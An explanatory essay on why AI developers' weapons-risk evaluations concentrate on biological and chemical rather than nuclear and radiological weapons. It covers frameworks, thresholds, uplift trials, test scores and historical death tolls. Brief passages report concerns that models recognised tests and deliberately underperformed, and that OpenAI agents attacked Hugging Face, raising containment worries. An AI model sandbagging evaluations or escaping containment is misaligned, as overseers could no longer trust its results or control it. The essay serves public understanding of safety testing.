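# Why AI risk evaluations concentrate on biological and chemical weapons rather than nuclear and radiological ones

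## The four kinds of weapon and what an AI evaluation measures

Companies that build large AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to serious harm, including harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Most of the CBRN testing that developers publish concerns biology. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called biological weapons "a major initial focus" of its evaluations in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the maker of ChatGPT tests for severe harm, gives biological tests priority over chemical ones and leaves nuclear and radiological capabilities in a separate group for further research.

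Anyone judging that split has to start with what the four weapons have in common, which is less than the shared name suggests.

### How each weapon does harm

A chemical weapon relies on the toxicity of a chemical to kill or injure on purpose, according to *What is a Chemical Weapon?* by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty against such weapons. The treaty treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose and in an amount that fits that purpose, so a substance that one factory uses as a raw material can be a weapon elsewhere.

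Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or plants, according to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, *Biological weapons*). An important difference among these organisms is whether the disease they cause passes from person to person. *Farewell to WMD* (Enemark, 2011), which argues against lumping different kinds of weapon together, contrasts anthrax with smallpox. Anthrax is not contagious, so it harms only the people whom the release reaches, and antibiotics can treat it. Smallpox is contagious, and doctors usually cannot treat it after infection, though the virus no longer circulates in nature. Anthropic uses a virus as its example when it argues that a biological attack could spread far beyond its first target, and the argument does not apply to anthrax.

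Toxins fall between these two kinds. They are poisons produced by living organisms, such as ricin from the castor bean, but they act like chemical weapons because they cannot multiply or pass from one victim to the next. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention both prohibit them, as the OPCW explains. In *Biological Agents*, the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR) says that biological agents work through infection or "intoxication", meaning poisoning. An examiner could therefore class a test question about a toxin as either chemical or biological.

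A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The familiar version is the dirty bomb, which uses an ordinary explosive. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*, most such devices would not release enough radiation to kill people or make them severely ill. The agency expects fear, contaminated property and an expensive clean-up, and it prefers the phrase "weapon of mass disruption".

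A nuclear weapon gets its explosive energy from a chain reaction in fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain one, and does its damage within moments through blast, heat and radiation. Enemark stresses that nothing, including medicine, can lessen these immediate effects. Nuclear and radiological weapons share little besides radioactivity, and the NRC puts a nuclear explosion at millions of times the power of a dirty bomb.

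Like a contagious disease, radioactive material from a nuclear explosion can travel a long way, but it thins out and becomes less harmful as it spreads, while a contagious organism multiplies in each new person it infects.

### Where the group names come from

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" is older than the atomic bomb. The Oxford English Dictionary's early citation dates from 1937. In *Antedating of "Weapon of Mass Destruction"* (2023), an exchange on a mailing list for students of American English, Bill Mullins rejected a proposed newspaper example from 1934 because it seemed to refer to armaments in general, and he doubted whether the 1937 citation belonged either.

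Enemark traces the modern meaning to November 1945, when the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for the elimination of atomic weapons and other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". In 1948 a United Nations commission wrote the first definition, which covered the four kinds of weapon grouped together today: atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It also included any future weapon with comparable destructive effect.

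The Commission for Conventional Armaments wrote the list to mark off the weapons that fell outside its mandate. It grouped the four kinds of weapon together because none of them was conventional. Nobody had shown that they killed on a similar scale or that the same measures would stop them.

People then used the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" inconsistently. Until about the 1991 Gulf War, they nearly always meant only nuclear weapons. A 2006 survey by Seth Carus, which Enemark cites, found more than 40 definitions, some broad enough to include high explosives or cyber attacks. American criminal law also defines the term very broadly, and prosecutors used that definition to convict Timothy McVeigh for the Oklahoma City truck bomb, which was none of the four kinds of weapon.

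The term "CBRN" comes instead from the organisation of armies. According to a history of the US Army Chemical Corps on the website of Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense, the Corps began with chemical hazards, took on biological warfare in 1942 and added radiological warfare in 1949. "CBR" became its official term on 10 September 1951. The Corps later used "NBC", for nuclear, biological and chemical, in its doctrine, and replaced it with "CBRN" on 26 August 2005. Health agencies have since adopted the label. WHO's *Deliberate events* (2024) applies it to hazardous substances released deliberately, at any scale from poisoning one person to starting an epidemic.

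The grouping is practical for people who respond to attacks, because a unit that has to detect an invisible hazard, put on protective gear and decontaminate casualties can sensibly train for all four kinds of weapon. It is much less obviously useful for deciding where the danger lies. Enemark, who writes about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons but leaves radiological ones aside, thinks that grouping them makes the danger harder to judge, because the language of mass destruction hides the overriding threat of nuclear weapons, exaggerates the power of chemical ones, and encourages misleading analogies between nuclear and biological weapons.

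Of those three, Enemark puts nuclear weapons first, whereas AI developers have put biology first. These rankings need not conflict, because Enemark was comparing what the weapons can do, while a developer has to work out what its model adds to the danger. A model could add almost nothing to the greatest danger and still add a lot to a lesser one.

### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, to judge whether the model could contribute to serious harm. OpenAI runs these tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The company treats even that result as a lower bound, since somebody may later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities. Developers also run refusal tests, which are easy to confuse with capability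 evaluations but check whether a model declines dangerous requests. A developer can run refusal tests on a subject without measuring the model's knowledge of it.

Developers compare test results with a capability threshold, a predefined level of ability at which they say they will add safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, covers a model that gives a person with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. No responsible company can test this by asking volunteers to make a weapon, so developers use proxy tasks, which are harmless but draw on some of the same skills.

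OpenAI describes two layers of testing. Automated tests run on every model the framework covers, and each test has a preset score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. Slower studies, which the company calls "deep dives", check whether the automated tests can be trusted and may involve outside experts or laboratory work. When a model scores high, an internal group of company leaders reviews the evidence and may conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that they need a deeper study before deciding.

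The quantity that matters most in all this is uplift: how much better someone does with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A made-up example shows how to measure it. Forty volunteers each get an afternoon to plan a school laboratory experiment on whether sugar changes the speed at which bread dough rises. Twenty of them may use only the internet. The other twenty may use the internet and an AI model. Graders who do not know which plan came from which group mark them out of 20, looking for a proper comparison, enough repeats and a workable schedule. Suppose the internet group averages 11 and the model group averages 15:

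uplift = 15 − 11 = 4 points

The average of 15 alone is weak evidence of uplift, because people could have scored most of those points without the model. The design also fails if the task is too easy. If both groups average 19, the measured uplift is zero, but the model might still help a lot with a harder task.

In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, even without Claude. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to explain, may hold beginners back less than many had suggested. The hint is weak because a pilot with eight participants and simple procedures could hardly have shown much in either direction. Anthropic itself says that the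 pilot gave no strong evidence about uplift.

Anthropic has also run larger paper-based comparisons, in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for a hypothetical biological weapon and biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants who had Claude, with its safeguards removed, scored much higher than those who had only the internet. Producing a weapon takes much more than a written plan, and Anthropic says such trials leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials, and whether a real attacker would keep going.

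The size of the uplift also depends on what the model is compared with. Anthropic's control group had the internet as it stood at the time of the trial. OpenAI defines its threshold against the tools available in 2021, before the current kind of AI model came into wide use. The same model can therefore show more uplift against OpenAI's baseline than against Anthropic's.

Many published results are exam scores that compare a model's answers with those of human experts. Anthropic reports that on one such exam, about solving problems in virology laboratories, Claude went from below the expert level to comfortably above it within a year. That is good evidence that the knowledge is in the model, but exam scores do not measure uplift. An uplift trial tries to find out whether an untrained person could use that knowledge.

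### Who is using the model

When developers assess uplift, they mostly have a novice in mind. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic writes of people with basic training in science or engineering. Such a novice has more technical training than a typical member of the public but is not a specialist.

Unlike novices, expert teams already know the textbook material, so a model would have to help them do something new. OpenAI has a separate, higher threshold for a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. A state has its own scientists, secret archives, factories and budgets. The same answer from a model might help a novice past an obstacle, save an expert an afternoon and be no use to a government weapons programme. For biological weapons, UNODA similarly distinguishes development by states from the chance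 that new technology lets individuals or terrorist organisations acquire them.

The kind of user a developer worries about influences which weapons it considers, even before it runs any tests. Only states have ever built nuclear weapons, so a developer that starts with a novice acting alone will probably focus on other weapons. This may well be the right place to start, since a company that sells a chatbot to the public has more reason to worry about its customers than about governments. But it is an assumption, and Anthropic concedes that governments know things about threat actors' plans and intentions that a company doesn't.

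### Two meanings of "disproportionate"

People who say biology gets disproportionate attention may simply mean that it gets more than the other three kinds of weapon. Checking this requires rules for what to count. A tally of published tests could differ from a tally of money or staff time, and the counters must also decide how to classify toxins and whether to include refusal tests. Two people who agreed on the rules would get the same answer, though any public count will miss tests that governments run in secret.

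The complaint may also mean that biology gets more attention than its risk warrants, but counting tests cannot establish that. Suppose a developer publishes ten tests and eight concern biology. If biology accounted for 90% of the danger that AI adds, eight would be slightly too few. If nuclear weapons accounted for half of that danger but the developer, as a private company, had no way to test for them, eight biology tests might still be a sensible use of its testers. They would, however, give the public a poor picture of where the danger lay. Deciding between these cases requires judging how much harm each weapon could do, how much a model changes the odds of that harm, and whether a test would detect the change.

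In its framework, OpenAI sets a high bar for what counts as severe harm so that the gravest risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". It also reserves its closest tracking for risks it can measure, but a very large risk can also be very hard to measure. A developer that follows both rules will sometimes test a grave danger less than its size alone would warrant.

There is also no agreed figure for the size of the risk. Anthropic describes AI-assisted biological attack as a low-probability, high-impact risk, and adds in a footnote that its staff debate how large the risk is and whether anyone can estimate it meaningfully.

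## What developers and governments test for each kind of weapon

Developers have to choose what to test without an agreed figure for the risk, and the large ones publish their criteria. In a safety framework, a company sets out which abilities it will test and how it will respond if a model has them. It reports the results in a system card when it releases the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have revised their frameworks several times. Both first treated CBRN weapons as a single group but have since stopped setting thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons.

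### How OpenAI split the group

OpenAI's December 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* promised to build tests in several "Tracked Risk Categories" and to give each model a risk level before and after safeguards. CBRN was one of these categories, so all four kinds of weapon shared a single rating.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, made biological and chemical capabilities together a Tracked Category, an area that OpenAI tests at every covered release and ties to thresholds. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities, previously in the same group, to a Research Category, an area that the company studies but does not yet consider suitable for tracking. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the new version, lists four other Research Categories, all concerning how an AI system itself might behave, such as deliberately underperforming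 in tests. OpenAI attributed the move to the difficulty of getting materials and equipment and the secrecy of the relevant knowledge.

OpenAI kept nuclear weapons in its framework and did not say their risk was too small to matter. It gave them priority over radiological weapons for research because it expected the harm to be substantially greater. By contrast, it removed political persuasion altogether because those risks did not fit its definition of severe harm.

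The move changed what OpenAI has to do. In a Tracked Category, the company must test each covered model and hold back any model that reaches a threshold until it has adequate safeguards. It also promises to publish information about its capability evaluations for major releases, and it may bring in outside evaluators when a release seems to need deeper testing. In a Research Category, it promises to work on threat models and tests, periodically review the findings, and share summaries "where feasible". The number of tests OpenAI publishes for each kind of weapon therefore partly reflects this difference in publication rules. The company could do a good deal of nuclear work with the US government and publish none of it without breaking any promise in the framework.

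OpenAI says it would worry about a model that could meaningfully help create a radiological threat, or that could enable or greatly speed up the development of a nuclear threat, or access to one, "while remaining undetected". It attaches no levels or fixed consequences to this description, though it resembles a threshold. The listed response is to strengthen safeguards and consider further steps in consultation with the US government. In the meantime, OpenAI tests whether its models refuse high-risk questions about building weapons.

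### The five criteria for tracking

Version 2 also introduced a general rule for deciding what to track. OpenAI, which says that Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* partly informed the rule, tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

1. **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path by which advanced AI would enable severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
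3. **Severe:** at least one plausible scenario reaches the company's bar for severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
4. **Net new:** without advanced AI, nobody could bring about the outcome as described (at that scale, at that cost, or by that kind of attacker) with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

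A nuclear explosion meets the third and fifth criteria, so any reason for leaving it untracked must come from the others. OpenAI does not assess nuclear weapons against each of those. It says that some Research Categories need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, and its remarks about classified information suggest that this applies to nuclear weapons. Its remarks about fissile material and specialised equipment concern a different criterion, plausibility, because a model's advice does not lead to a weapon if the attacker cannot get the materials. Anyone challenging the decision would need to know how much weight OpenAI gave each point, because better tests would solve only the measurement problem.

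OpenAI moved radiological weapons to the Research Category largely for reasons that concern nuclear weapons. It says only that its nuclear work also informs its efforts on the "related but distinct" risks of radiological weapons. But a dirty bomb needs no fissile material and no secret design for a nuclear explosive, so neither of the main reasons for moving nuclear weapons applies to it. OpenAI might have a good case for the move under the severity criterion, but it does not make that argument. According to the NRC, most dirty bombs would not release enough radiation to kill people, and a costly clean-up would count as severe harm only if the damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars.

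### Where chemical weapons drop out of the thresholds

OpenAI's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, High, covers models that could help novices create known threats. A model that reaches it needs strong safeguards before release. A model reaches the upper threshold, Critical, if it could either help an expert develop a novel threat or, once someone connects it to tools and equipment, carry out the whole process of creating a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI's example of a novel threat is a new biological agent in the most dangerous class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. OpenAI says it will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

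Chemical weapons thus appear in the High threshold but not in the Critical one. A new chemical weapon might meet the Critical threshold's first condition, which mentions a biological agent only as an example, but it could not meet the second. In a footnote, OpenAI says that it puts biological tests first because biological threats could do more harm, and that it will use those tests as indicators for the whole category. The framework's worked example of a capability evaluation is also biological, with tests that follow a threat through five stages, from the initial idea to release.

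OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) still uses the three Tracked Categories of version 2: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI had said it would "evolve" the framework. It was concerned about containment, monitoring and the alignment of its models, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and early signs suggested that a new model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI did not discuss CBRN weapons in the post.

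### Anthropic's narrower thresholds

Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023 and whose changes it logs publicly (Anthropic, 2026). From 2023 to 2025, the policy covered CBRN weapons as a group. In October 2024, the company said its planned safeguards were meant especially for misuse involving any of the four types.

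Anthropic's thresholds became broader for a time. Version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 31 March 2025, added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Nuclear capabilities fit more naturally under this threshold than under one about novices.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. Since then, its weapons thresholds have covered only chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. In version 3.3, of 26 May 2026, the company revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on the updated threshold.

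Anthropic gives no reason in its log for leaving out nuclear and radiological weapons. The entry for version 3.0 describes new safety roadmaps and risk reports, and refers to a separate explanation of the whole rewrite. OpenAI's reasons might apply equally to Anthropic, but that is a guess. An explanation would have been useful, because a threshold for state programmes had been in the policy for less than a year and someone there must have had an argument for adding it.

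The two companies now have similar thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, with a lower one for known threats and an upper one for new threats. They differ in how they treat nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI put these in a named category outside its thresholds and gave some reasons, so outsiders can at least dispute that decision.

Google DeepMind has also been revising its framework. It says that it aims to address risks in proportion to their severity, and that it has sharpened the definitions of its "critical capability levels" to identify the threats that need the strictest governance (Google DeepMind, 2025). On 17 April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind considers severity, but severity alone would not put biological weapons ahead of nuclear ones. That ranking also requires a premise about how likely each threat is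 or how much a model adds to it.

### What the law adds

Regulators use the wider group, which includes nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the baseline requirements of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). In it, OpenAI commits to assessing and reducing the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, as well as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI systems.

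The threshold for serious harm is also much lower there. OpenAI includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. The thresholds in its own framework are thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars, at least twenty times higher for deaths and a hundred times higher for money. Chemical and radiological attacks that fall short of OpenAI's own definition of severe harm could well meet the lower thresholds.

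OpenAI's tiers for CBRN risk hardly differ from its existing thresholds, despite the wider list and lower bar. Tier 1 covers models that add little to what people can already find, or that give experts minor help. Tier 2 repeats the High threshold, which covers helping novices with "known biological or chemical threats". Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold. For nuclear and radiological threats, OpenAI repeats its earlier explanation about physical barriers and classified information and says it will keep developing threat models.

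Read literally, these tiers don't cover a model that gives a novice a great deal of help with a radiological weapon. Tier 2 names only biological and chemical threats, and Tier 3 doesn't apply because a dirty bomb is neither novel nor biological. OpenAI could still act on such a finding, because it says it judges each case on all the available evidence and promises to weigh the remaining risk before release. But the tiers set no level of radiological ability for its testers to look for. In response to a legal document that names all four kinds of weapon, OpenAI has so far changed its description of its duties more than its published thresholds.

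### Counting the tests

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight named tests under the heading "Biological and Chemical". GPT-Rosalind-6 is a model for biology and drug development that OpenAI released on 30 October 2026 to organisations it approves.

All eight tests are for biology, and none is for the other three kinds of weapon. Six have a biological subject in their titles: general knowledge of biological risk, problem-solving in virology, the protein shell of a virus that gene therapists use as a carrier, the function of a human protein, the entry of coronaviruses into cells, and the joint evolution of bacterial viruses and plasmids (small loops of DNA found in bacteria). The other two, ProtocolQA Open-Ended and TroubleshootingBench, concern laboratory procedures. They count as biological here because OpenAI's framework says its biological tests cover laboratory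 troubleshooting.

The addendum does include a chemistry test, but in the chapter on the model's benefits. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the score in medicinal chemistry rose from 28.9% for the previous version to 49.6%. OpenAI therefore measures this model's chemical skill and presents it as a selling point.

A model made for biologists is especially likely to be tested on biology, so the count should be checked against a general-purpose model. The card for GPT-6.2 shows a similar pattern. In its part on biological and chemical capabilities, OpenAI groups the threshold tests under "High biological capabilities" and "Critical biological capabilities", then adds some further assessments. Neither heading mentions chemistry. The other parts of the capabilities chapter cover cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and none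 covers nuclear or radiological weapons.

Titles are a rough guide to what a test covers, since a test of biological risk knowledge could include questions about toxins. But none of these eight could reasonably be classified as a test of nuclear risk.

The table sets the companies' rules beside this count.

| Document | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear | Radiological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first framework (2023) | Part of one CBRN category | Part of one CBRN category | Part of one CBRN category | Part of one CBRN category |
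| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | High and Critical thresholds; tests come first | Named in the High threshold; biological tests serve as indicators | Research only; refusal tests | Research only; refusal tests |
| OpenAI, framework for EU and Californian rules | Named; in Tiers 2 and 3 | Named; in Tier 2 | Named; no tier of its own | Named; no tier of its own |
| OpenAI, tests listed for GPT-Rosalind-6 (2026) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
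| Anthropic, policy from 2023 to 2025 | Part of the CBRN group | Part of the CBRN group | Part of the CBRN group | Part of the CBRN group |
| Anthropic, policy since February 2026 | CB-1 and CB-2 | CB-1 and CB-2 | No threshold | No threshold |

Government testing is harder to put in a table. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examines some models before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the institute's sections on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as intended, and on monitorability, meaning how well overseers can spot bad behaviour by watching the model's reasoning and actions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the institute as one of three outside testers of Anthropic's newest model. Such a listing is not evidence that a government tested for any particular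 weapon. OpenAI comes closest to leaving a subject to government when it says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, but that statement doesn't establish whether any government has done the testing.

### What the tests have found

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, on 17 July 2025. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes a decision to "treat" the launch as High in the biological and chemical category. OpenAI explains in its governance framework that it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. It adds that some of its tests can help show that a model is below a threshold but cannot establish that it is above one. OpenAI can therefore rate a model High while considerable doubt remains about whether a novice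 could create a weapon with the model's help.

OpenAI's biology rating has not changed since. GPT-Rosalind-6 and both versions of GPT-6.2, Astra and Sol, are rated High, according to the card's summary as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates all three models Critical, its top rating and one level above High.

The results for GPT-Rosalind-6 show how much these scores depend on how OpenAI marks them. Infobae reports that the model has the same weights (the numbers that fix how a model works) as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. On the test of biological risk knowledge, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. Since the weights are identical, the obvious explanation for the 15-point gap is that GPT-6 Astra refused questions it could have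 got right.

OpenAI's threshold for possible High capability on this test is 80%, and both raw scores are below it. The company therefore calculates another score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for knowledge that safety training may hide. This raises GPT-Rosalind-6 to 85.0%, above the threshold. The adjustment is deliberately cautious, since a model may also refuse questions it would have got wrong. With the adjustment, the model passes the High threshold on three of the four tests that have one. OpenAI warns that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully assess a model's capacity to cause biological harm.

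Outside testers run into similar problems. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had scored GPT-6 Astra at 61.6% on a test called World Class Bio. OpenAI corrected this to 59.2% because the model had been able to search the web during the test and the models in the comparison had not. The correction is small, but differences in test conditions like this one determine whether two scores can be compared.

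With GPT-6.2, scores fell slightly on the High-level biology tests and rose slightly on the Critical-level ones. thezvi, a blogger who reviews system cards, worries that the models may have recognised that they were being tested and held back. He doubts that they deserve a Critical rating for biology, but he isn't confident of this. OpenAI lists deliberate underperformance as one of its Research Categories and says it will either find a way of testing that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

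There are no comparable scores for nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI has set no threshold for them, so its system cards cannot rate a model as above or below one. If a card rates a model "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and gives no nuclear rating, that does not mean the model knows little about nuclear weapons. The same has applied to Anthropic since February 2026.

The emphasis on biology carries over from testing into products, as in Anthropic's latest release. The company sells one underlying model in two versions, and Fable 5.2, the widely available one, has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology than Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reports that Fable's filters block most biology research tasks and send them to an older model, Opus 5. Researchers who need more access can apply for Mythos through a life sciences verification programme. In early testing,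 blocks on biology requests fell by about 40% from the previous version, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The filters hinder legitimate biologists because many of their questions resemble ones an attacker might ask.

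## How much harm each weapon could do

Both companies put biology first largely because of the harm it could do. Anthropic attributed its early focus on biological weapons to their potential consequences, and OpenAI gives severity as its reason for testing biology before chemistry. The argument behind this runs in three steps:

1. A contagious agent spreads from the people an attacker infects to people the attacker never reached.
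2. The size of the attack therefore sets no fixed upper limit on the harm.
3. Since the harm could be so large, the expected harm is large even if people rarely attempt such attacks.

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths has the same expected harm as the certain death of a thousand people. Anthropic relied on this idea in its February 2026 risk report, where it called the expected harm of biological attacks substantial "even if the overall rate of attempts is relatively small".

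### Harm that spreads and harm that scales

Chemical weapons, dirty bombs and anthrax harm only the people the material reaches. To hurt ten times as many people, an attacker would need roughly ten times as much material or ten separate attacks, so Anthropic expects that chemical attackers would have to carry out many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe. Each nuclear weapon does vastly more harm, but the total also grows with the power of the weapons and the number that go off.

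A contagious disease works differently. Epidemiologists describe its spread with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Suppose an outbreak starts with 10 people and R is 2. Those 10 infect 20 others, who infect 40, and after ten rounds the total is:

10 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,470 people

If an outbreak doubles every round, starting with 100 people instead of 10 makes little difference in the long run, because 10 cases become 100 in just over three rounds. But if R is 0.5, 10 people infect 5 others, who infect two or three more, and the outbreak dies out after about 20 cases. Its final size is then proportional to the number of people infected at the start, just as with a weapon that doesn't spread. The argument therefore applies only to contagious agents whose R stays above 1 long enough for the disease to travel, and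 Anthropic does say that it prioritizes biological threats "with pandemic potential".

The harm from a contagious pathogen still has a limit, though the attacker doesn't set it. Each case infects fewer people as the population becomes immune or avoids contact, and the disease eventually runs out of people to infect. Anthropic considers it implausible that a pathogen alone, even a novel one, would drive humanity extinct, and thezvi agrees in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this is unlikely.

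A pandemic also takes months, whereas a nuclear explosion does its immediate damage before anyone can respond. Nearly all the deaths from COVID-19 came after scientists had identified the virus. But Anthropic thinks that robust defences against biological and chemical weapons are hard to build and that an attack might come without early warning. OpenAI similarly writes that society would have few safeguards against a novel agent of the most dangerous class. Both assessments depend as much on the state of public health, which governments could improve, as on the weapon. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to make these improvements and warns that disease surveillance systems and stockpiles take years to build.

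### The scale of past events

The table below shows the harm done by past events, few of which were attacks. The figures for Hiroshima and Nagasaki cover deaths within two to four months of the bombings and come from the Radiation Effects Research Foundation, a joint Japanese and American body that studies the survivors. The figure for Goiânia, a Brazilian city where people unknowingly handled radioactive material from a disused medical machine, comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1988 report on the accident. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives the tolls for smallpox and for the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001. The two pandemic figures come from Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), as quoted by Anthropic.

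| Event | Kind of event | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox among the Aztecs, 1519–1520 | Natural disease, brought by colonists | 5–8 million |
| Influenza, 1918 | Natural pandemic | 2% of the world's population |
| COVID-19 | Pandemic of disputed origin | 7–13 million |
| Hiroshima, 1945 | Nuclear attack by a state | 90,000–166,000 |
| Nagasaki, 1945 | Nuclear attack by a state | 60,000–80,000 |
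| Goiânia, 1987 | Radiological accident | 4 |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Biological attack | 5 |

Every death toll in the millions comes from a disease that nobody released as an attack. (People still argue whether the virus behind COVID-19 came from animals or a laboratory accident, but neither would be an attack.) The only attacks in the table that killed tens of thousands of people were nuclear.

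In 1763, long before modern biology, the British commander Jeffery Amherst plotted to infect Native Americans with smallpox. About a hundred Native Americans died in the Ohio Country that year, according to Transformer, and it is unclear how many of those deaths came from his plan rather than from other outbreaks. The episode is a poor guide to what a modern attack could do, but it shows that when a disease is already circulating, it is hard to tell an attacker's victims from other people who caught it.

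The radiation accident at Goiânia killed four people and disrupted many more lives. Officials checked about 112,000 people for radiation and found contamination on 249 of them, and workers demolished several houses. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise expects a dirty bomb to cause few deaths but wide disruption, although nobody at Goiânia was trying to spread the material.

With so few real attacks to go on, analysts have modelled them. A well-known comparison comes from the US Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that served Congress, in *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993). For a single missile warhead landing on a city, the agency estimated these deaths:

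| Warhead | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Sarin (a chemical nerve agent) | 60–200 |
| Anthrax | 30,000–100,000 |
| Nuclear weapon about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb | 23,000–80,000 |
| Hydrogen bomb | 570,000–1.9 million |

The range of deaths for each weapon depends on how densely populated the city might be. On these figures, anthrax kills about as many people as a small nuclear weapon and 500 times as many as sarin, which strongly supports ranking biological weapons above chemical ones. The figures don't support the argument from contagion, though, because anthrax doesn't spread from person to person. The agency also modelled a missile, which is a state's weapon, and assumed the biological warhead worked. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. Most of the gap between five deaths and 30,000 reflects what the attacker was able and willing to do, which a table of possible death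 tolls leaves out.

### Pandemic losses as a yardstick

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic illustrates the possible cost of a biological attack with several estimates of the cost of COVID-19, which differ a good deal. In mid-2020 the United Nations expected the world to lose nearly $8.5 trillion of output over 2020 and 2021. A few months later the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast a loss of $11 trillion over those two years and $28 trillion by 2025. By 2022 the IMF's estimate was lower, at $13.8 trillion by 2024. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan add to that $10 trillion to $17 trillion in future productivity and earnings lost to disrupted schooling. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates about $16 trillion for the United States alone because it also puts a price on death and illness.

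Even the lowest of these figures is many times the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the disagreement hardly matters for that definition. Some earlier pandemics were worse than COVID-19. Anthropic also quotes estimates that the 1918 influenza cut economic output by 6% and that the Black Death killed 30% of Europe's population.

Losses from past pandemics show how much harm a biological attack could do if it succeeded on the largest scale, but they are a bad estimate of the harm from a typical attack. Anthropic argues that because pathogens have caused some of the worst disasters in human history, "an effective attack using one is clearly a catastrophic risk". This is fair if "effective" means that the attack starts a pandemic, because a virus would spread between people in much the same way however it first reached them. But COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza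 are well known because they spread out of control, and the average loss would be far lower if it included all the outbreaks that died out.

The same report is frank about the record of actual attacks. Anthropic says that terrorists' chemical and biological attacks have been rare, with limited casualties, and that the methods for estimating AI's effect on their likelihood are still very uncertain. It nevertheless thinks that even a modest increase in the risk should be a high priority. A calculation from its August 2026 report, which thezvi quotes, helps to explain why. If an event as damaging as COVID-19 had a 1% chance of happening each year, Anthropic reckons, the expected damage could exceed hundreds of billions of dollars. Using the IMF's later figure for lost output:

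1% × $13.8 trillion = $138 billion a year

The expected damage rises to between $238 billion and $308 billion a year when losses from disrupted schooling are included, so Anthropic's phrase fits only if damage includes more than lost output.

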